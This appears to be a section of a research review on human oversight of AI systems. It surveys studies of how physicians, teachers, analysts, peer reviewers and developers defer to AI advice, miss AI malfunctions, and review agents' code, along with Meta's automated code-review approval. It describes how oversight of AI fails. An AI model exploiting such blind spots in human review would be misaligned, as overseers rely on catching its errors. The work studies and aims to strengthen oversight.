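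*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a tool that shows people an agent's choices while the agent is still working. The tool, Sidecar, is a chat panel beside the main agent that lists decisions the user's instructions left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck dinner needs, and suggests directions to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web applications.

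Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of on their own. The median was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without it (p = .021). The median rating for mental demand was 5 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. The statement most relevant to judgement calls, "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for", had medians of 6 with Sidecar and 5 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .242).

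Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else and intervened. Pu and colleagues did not measure how often people overruled the agent or whether the finished work suited them better, so their study does not show that Sidecar reduces deference. They also tested the whole panel at once, so people may have considered more alternatives because of the chat or the suggestions rather than the list of decisions.

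Which decisions are worth listing also depends on the reader. A designer with no coding background found decisions about an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left that level of detail to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font. A tool that lists every open choice would make it hard for readers to find the few they care about.

A stronger test would combine such a display with randomly assigned leans. Some participants would work with an agent that argues for its assigned side, and others with one that also presents the best case for the alternative, one of the remedies Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. If the effect of the lean fell from 72 points to 30, the display would have made people's choices depend much less on the agent. Researchers would also need to count coding errors, because a display that led people to ignore the agent altogether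 would reduce the effect to zero but could also deprive them of the agent's help with the code.

### The same mistake with a different label

People might defer to an agent because of its advice or because it is an AI. An experiment can separate these by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a human's or an AI's. The researchers also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

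This task did have a correct answer. The news site Silicon Canals describes an example in which four of the five parts of a student's answer have ticks. That makes the work worth eight points, but the score beside it is five. The screen shows everything a teacher needs to find the mistake.

Teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed an AI had given it, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities. Yet they did not claim to trust AI more, as shown by the headline of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. As in several of the experiments on explanations, people's stated trust poorly predicted their behaviour.

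A label experiment isolates the effect of what people believe about the source. Real AI graders and human graders differ in how often they are wrong, what mistakes they make and how well they explain themselves, among other things. Here the student's work and the wrong score were the same under both labels, so those differences can't explain the result. The experiment also varied whether the wrong score was too harsh or too lenient, which helps separate two possible effects of the AI label. If the label made teachers less attentive, they should overlook harsh and lenient mistakes alike. If they think of AI as a strict but objective marker, the label should matter more for harsh mistakes.

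The label alone can't show why teachers held back. They may have thought the AI had applied a rule they didn't know about, or felt less responsible for its score. The experiment also doesn't show how many mistakes teachers would miss with real grading software, which might give a persuasive explanation for a wrong score or make errors that are harder to see.

Researchers could also use labels to make the comparison with human advice that the trial of 50 analysts lacked. They could randomise which option an adviser favours and, separately, whether participants are told that the same written arguments come from an AI agent or a colleague. If the adviser's preference had an effect of 72 points under both labels, people would be responding to the arguments, or to hearing only one side, and a warning that the adviser is an AI would probably not help much.

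## Practitioners at work: expert trials, field experiments and interviews

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or volunteers, judging cases that did not matter to them. Practitioners know the work better, and on the job they also have deadlines, habits and a personal stake in the outcome. Researchers have studied them by giving them prepared cases, running experiments inside their ordinary work, and asking them how they oversee AI.

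### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system stops working. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They were told that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in testing, but the researchers had scripted its advice to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

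Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. With only two possible answers and the AI's last ten all wrong, participants must have followed it 42% of the time in that block. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

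The trial also tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI. A random half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues expected deciding first to help people reject bad advice, but in the last block those who decided first were right 52.1% of the time and the others 64.6%. The change across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = .037). There is no sign that deciding first helped, but the gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it may not have done harm.

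The first answers of the people who decided alone did not become significantly less accurate over the session, so the later recordings were probably no harder and tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall. These participants often abandoned a correct first answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people mostly kept their first answers.

The advertised accuracy may explain the difference. If their mistakes are unrelated, a physician who is right on 75% of recordings and believes the AI is right on 96% should expect to be right in only 11% of their disagreements. Deferring to the AI is reasonable given that belief, but keeping the belief is a mistake. The physician should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of recordings, but would disagree with the AI in the last block on 75%. The participants who decided first could see these disagreements,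 yet they lost confidence in their own first answers, even though those answers stayed about as accurate.

A hospital could count such disagreements across many physicians and notice a malfunction that individual physicians blame on their own judgement. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers can detect malfunctions more easily than a busy physician, because they can monitor the system at scale.

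The trial was harder than practice because participants had no patient to examine and rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average. It was easier because they had no other duties and the AI failed completely within one session. A real system might fail only for certain patients, which would be harder to notice.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations can help experts considerably. In their first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. In the second, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly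 chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap of the areas that the AI had flagged as suspicious or relevant.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
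| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people found and the share of sound items they passed. It rose in both experiments, and the heatmaps did not slow people down.

Factory workers with heatmaps found more defects and were better at both following the AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps improved only by raising fewer false alarms, not by finding more lesions. Judging from the reported figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays, compared with 68% without heatmaps. They followed the AI more often when it was right but overruled it slightly less often when it was wrong. Agreeing with it more often still improved their results because it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

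Both experiments provide little evidence on wrong advice. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each, so 96.9% and 50.8% each describe how one group handled five particular images. Different mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

Differences in how easy the explanations were to check could account for the contrast. Siemens workers had a reference image of a faultless board beside each product, so they could quickly compare the area highlighted by a heatmap with the same area in the reference image. A radiologist has no faultless image of the same patient's chest and still has to interpret a highlighted shadow. This would also fit the pooled studies, in which the average gain from explanations was close to zero, since few explanations are as easy to check as a mark on a circuit board.

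### The same fraud analysts under two sets of conditions

Senoner and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their experiments cannot show whether the score itself helped. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases with the transaction data alone, with a model's fraud score added, or with both the score and an explanation of it added. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three widely used methods that estimate how much each feature of a transaction contributed to its score.

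The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored some of that accuracy. A study that compared only the score with and without explanations would have reported a success and missed that the analysts were most accurate without AI.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts and new transactions, under conditions closer to the real job. They lowered the share of fraudulent transactions from half to 15%, the actual rate among those that analysts review. Analysts could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any benefit came from the explanations' content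 or just from having something to look at.

The share of purchases that are fraudulent can determine whether explanations raise or lower accuracy. Suppose explanations make analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 10 more of every 100 fraudulent purchases but also block 5 more of every 100 honest ones. Accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points if half the purchases are fraudulent, but falls by 2.75 points if only 15% are.

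Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of money:

percent dollar regret = 1 − (revenue realised ÷ revenue possible with perfect decisions)

The calculation accounts for each purchase's value, the penalties for letting fraud through, and the chance that an honest customer never returns after a blocked purchase. An analyst who blocks one honest order for $2,000 makes fewer mistakes than one who blocks four honest orders for $50 each, but puts ten times as much revenue at risk.

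Under these conditions, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved decisions. They had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the apparent benefit. Three analysts are also too few to generalize from, however many transactions they review. Still, the conclusion changed even though the same people did nearly the same task, which is a good reason to distrust results from experiments in which half the cases are bad.

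### AI feedback for 20,000 peer reviews

In a field experiment, researchers randomise something within people's ordinary work. One of the largest involving an AI review tool took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which read each peer review along with the paper and sent the reviewer private suggestions. Most of its suggestions were to make vague criticisms more specific. It could also point out passages of the paper that answered a reviewer's question, and flag rude remarks. The reviewers were judging other researchers' papers rather than an AI's work, but the tool, like an AI critic, gave them reasons to reconsider a judgement.

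The researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, a random half, or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This selected 22,467 reviews, and 22,364 served as the control group. The tool sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews and generated no suggestions for most of the others.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's effect because it leaves out selected reviews that were good enough to need no feedback, while similar reviews remain in the control group. Dividing the known revisions by all selected reviews gives 22.4%, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

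Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words after the reviewer first posted them, compared with 7 for control reviews. Authors' replies to the selected reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. These effects are small, but random assignment makes them credible. The paper also reports that reviews grew by 80 words when the reviewer revised them after feedback, but this doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because more conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to revise.

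Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the tool's suggestions, so the result shows how much the tool can help when reviewers adopt most of its suggestions, not its average effect.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether decisions improved, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Better reviews could lead a conference to accept 50 good papers in place of 50 weak ones without changing the acceptance rate. Consistency is one possible measure. In a 2014 experiment at another AI conference, which Thakkar and colleagues cite, two independent committees disagreed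 on about a quarter of papers. If feedback reduced that figure, decisions would depend less on chance, though both committees could still make the same mistake.

### AI-suggested fixes at Meta

At Meta, as at most software companies, a colleague reviews and comments on each code change, and its author then makes corrections. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes the correction for the author to accept. Before releasing it widely, the company ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to check that it did not slow reviews down. In the first, both reviewers and authors saw the AI's fixes. In the second, authors saw them in full, but reviewers had to click to expand them. Each trial had its own control group without AI fixes.

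| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% (p = .029) | +0.4% (p = .86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < .001) | +1.2% (p = .66) |
| Total time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = .095) | +0.3% (p = .67) |

Reviewers slowed down because they felt responsible for checking the AI's fixes as well as the author's code. Collapsing the fixes seems to have solved this, and Meta released the tool in that form. But the second trial's p-value of .66 implies a margin of error of about 5.5 points around the 1.2%, so the trial does not rule out a slowdown as large as the first one's.

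Maddila and colleagues do not say whether they randomly assigned engineers or individual code changes to the two conditions. If they assigned code changes, the same reviewer could have worked in both conditions and carried habits from one to the other.

The extra reviewing time may have been worthwhile, since a reviewer who reads an AI fix might catch a fault in it, but neither trial measured faults. Authors accepted fixes for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change when reviewers could see the fixes, and 10.5% when the fixes were collapsed. Authors were thus about as willing to use the fixes when reviewers were less likely to have read them. It is unknown whether more faulty fixes got through as a result.

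### What acceptance rates leave out

Meta then replaced GPT-4o, which had generated the first fixes, with two models in turn, both trained on its own code. The acceptance rate rose to 16.1% with the first and 19.8% with the second. Meta gave each model to everyone at once instead of randomising access, the first over Christmas and the second in February, so differences in the work at those times may have contributed to the increases.

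The rate also depends on the denominator, as it does for clicks. The last model's rate was 19.8% of all comments that called for a code change, but 28.7% of the fixes that authors saw. On a benchmark of 206 carefully selected comments, the same model's fix exactly matched the human fix 68% of the time, so the benchmark score was a poor guide to how often authors would accept its fixes.

The acceptance rate can also rise while results get worse. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments. Authors accept 10 fixes from an older model, one with a hidden fault, and 20 from a newer model, five with hidden faults. Acceptance has doubled and sound fixes have risen from 9 to 15, but faulty fixes have risen from 1 to 5. If one faulty fix does more harm than 1.5 sound fixes do good, the company was better off with the older model. Meta's tool showed authors only fixes that had passed automatic checks or that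 a reviewer had approved, so any remaining faults would tend to be ones that such checks miss.

Revised text has the same problem. One ICLR reviewer complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The tool suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This counts as an adopted suggestion, and the questions may well have helped the authors, but it does not show that the reviewer thought further about the paper or judged it more accurately.

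### Using later outcomes as ground truth

When companies lack ground truth, they can partly make up for it by tracking what later goes wrong. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) does this for RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Meta introduced RADAR because AI agents were producing code faster than people could review it. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers later reversed the changes it approved a third as often as other changes, and the approved changes caused production incidents, such as service failures, a fiftieth as often.

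These figures do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles only changes that already look safe. One of its filters is a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, even before any review.

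A fair test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers and compare later incidents. Incidents are rare, so the test would need more changes than a laboratory could supply. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident without human review and one in 2,000 with it, each group would need about 47,000 changes for 80% power. RADAR handles about 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could collect enough in four days, although it would have to wait longer for the incidents to appear.

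*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, also recommends following changes after approval and linking later defects and maintenance to the evidence that reviewers had at the time. Later outcomes are also an incomplete measure, because incidents reveal bad changes that reviewers approved but not good changes that they wrongly rejected.

Realistic studies are also hard for outsiders to check or repeat. Meta has not released the data it used to train and test its fixes, and Amarasinghe and colleagues had to withhold the online shop's name to discuss their results. The tool may also change before anyone can repeat the study. Meta used three different models in under five months, so a precise estimate for one of them was soon out of date. Schlicker and colleagues used a scripted AI, which avoids this problem, and published their full data.

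### Trust over three weeks

Most experiments on review tools last an hour or two, which may be too short to get past people's first impressions. Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues (2026), in *It Became My Buddy, But I’m Not Afraid to Disagree*, followed 12 professional usability evaluators through five sessions over three weeks. The evaluators watched videos of people using a product and identified the problems those people ran into. Each analysed 15 videos, some without AI, some with an assistant that behaved like a novice and some with one that behaved like an experienced colleague. The experienced assistant gave more accurate answers, and the two assistants also made different numbers of suggestions.

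Evaluators' trust was high in the first session, dipped in the second, recovered in the third and then stayed high. They could not distinguish the two assistants' expertise until the second session, but eventually rated the experienced one significantly more trustworthy, efficient and complete. Researchers who ran only one session would have recorded the high initial trust and might have concluded that the assistant's quality did not affect it.

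Early on, the evaluators also tended to go through a video twice, but later most went through it once. This made them more efficient and may have been a sensible response to a tool they had learned to use, but it could also mean that they had stopped looking for problems the assistant missed. The number of problems they reported is not enough to settle this, because nobody has a complete list of the usability problems in a video. Planting a few known problems in the last session's videos would help show which explanation is right.

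### How developers say they oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 16 of whom used coding agents several times a week or more. They described four kinds of oversight:

- setting rules and limits before giving the agent a task
- working out a plan with the agent
- watching it work
- reviewing the result

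Most of the agent studies in earlier sections tested how people approve an agent's actions or review its results. A developer who has restricted what an agent can do and worked out a plan with it may need less from a review tool than a participant who receives a trace from someone else's session. Even if the experiments measure review accurately, they may therefore underestimate how well experienced users oversee agents overall.

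The interviews also showed that developers found agents' code difficult to review, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that this is risky. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which draws on the same interviews, reports that developers also assumed an agent would follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This may be a reasonable choice for a minor internal tool but a poor one for a payment system.

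Interviews can uncover practices that no experimenter thought to test, but they cannot show how common or effective those practices are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. People's accounts of their own checking are also unreliable, as Dissanayake and colleagues found.

### Whether long use erodes the skill to oversee

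Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. They build on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. A developer who mostly approves an agent's code writes less code, gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work, and approves more of it unread. Newcomers may never acquire that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop: if companies train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could reinforce poor work.

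They propose that agents pause at important moments in ways that make people think, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying skill.

The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from tasks such as essay writing, not from studies that follow people overseeing agents for months or years. The unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers rose, which suggests that practice with an AI tool does not always erode skill. However, those fact-checkers had been checking claims themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about people who stop doing so.

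Testing the argument would require measuring people's unaided skill repeatedly over a long period. Cognitive forcing is one way to do this, because each first answer shows how someone judges a case without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time and did not improve their decisions in the trial. An employer could ask for a first answer on a random tenth of cases, including some whose correct answers are already known. Falling accuracy on the known cases would suggest that people were losing the skill, while a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI could mean that the AI had changed.
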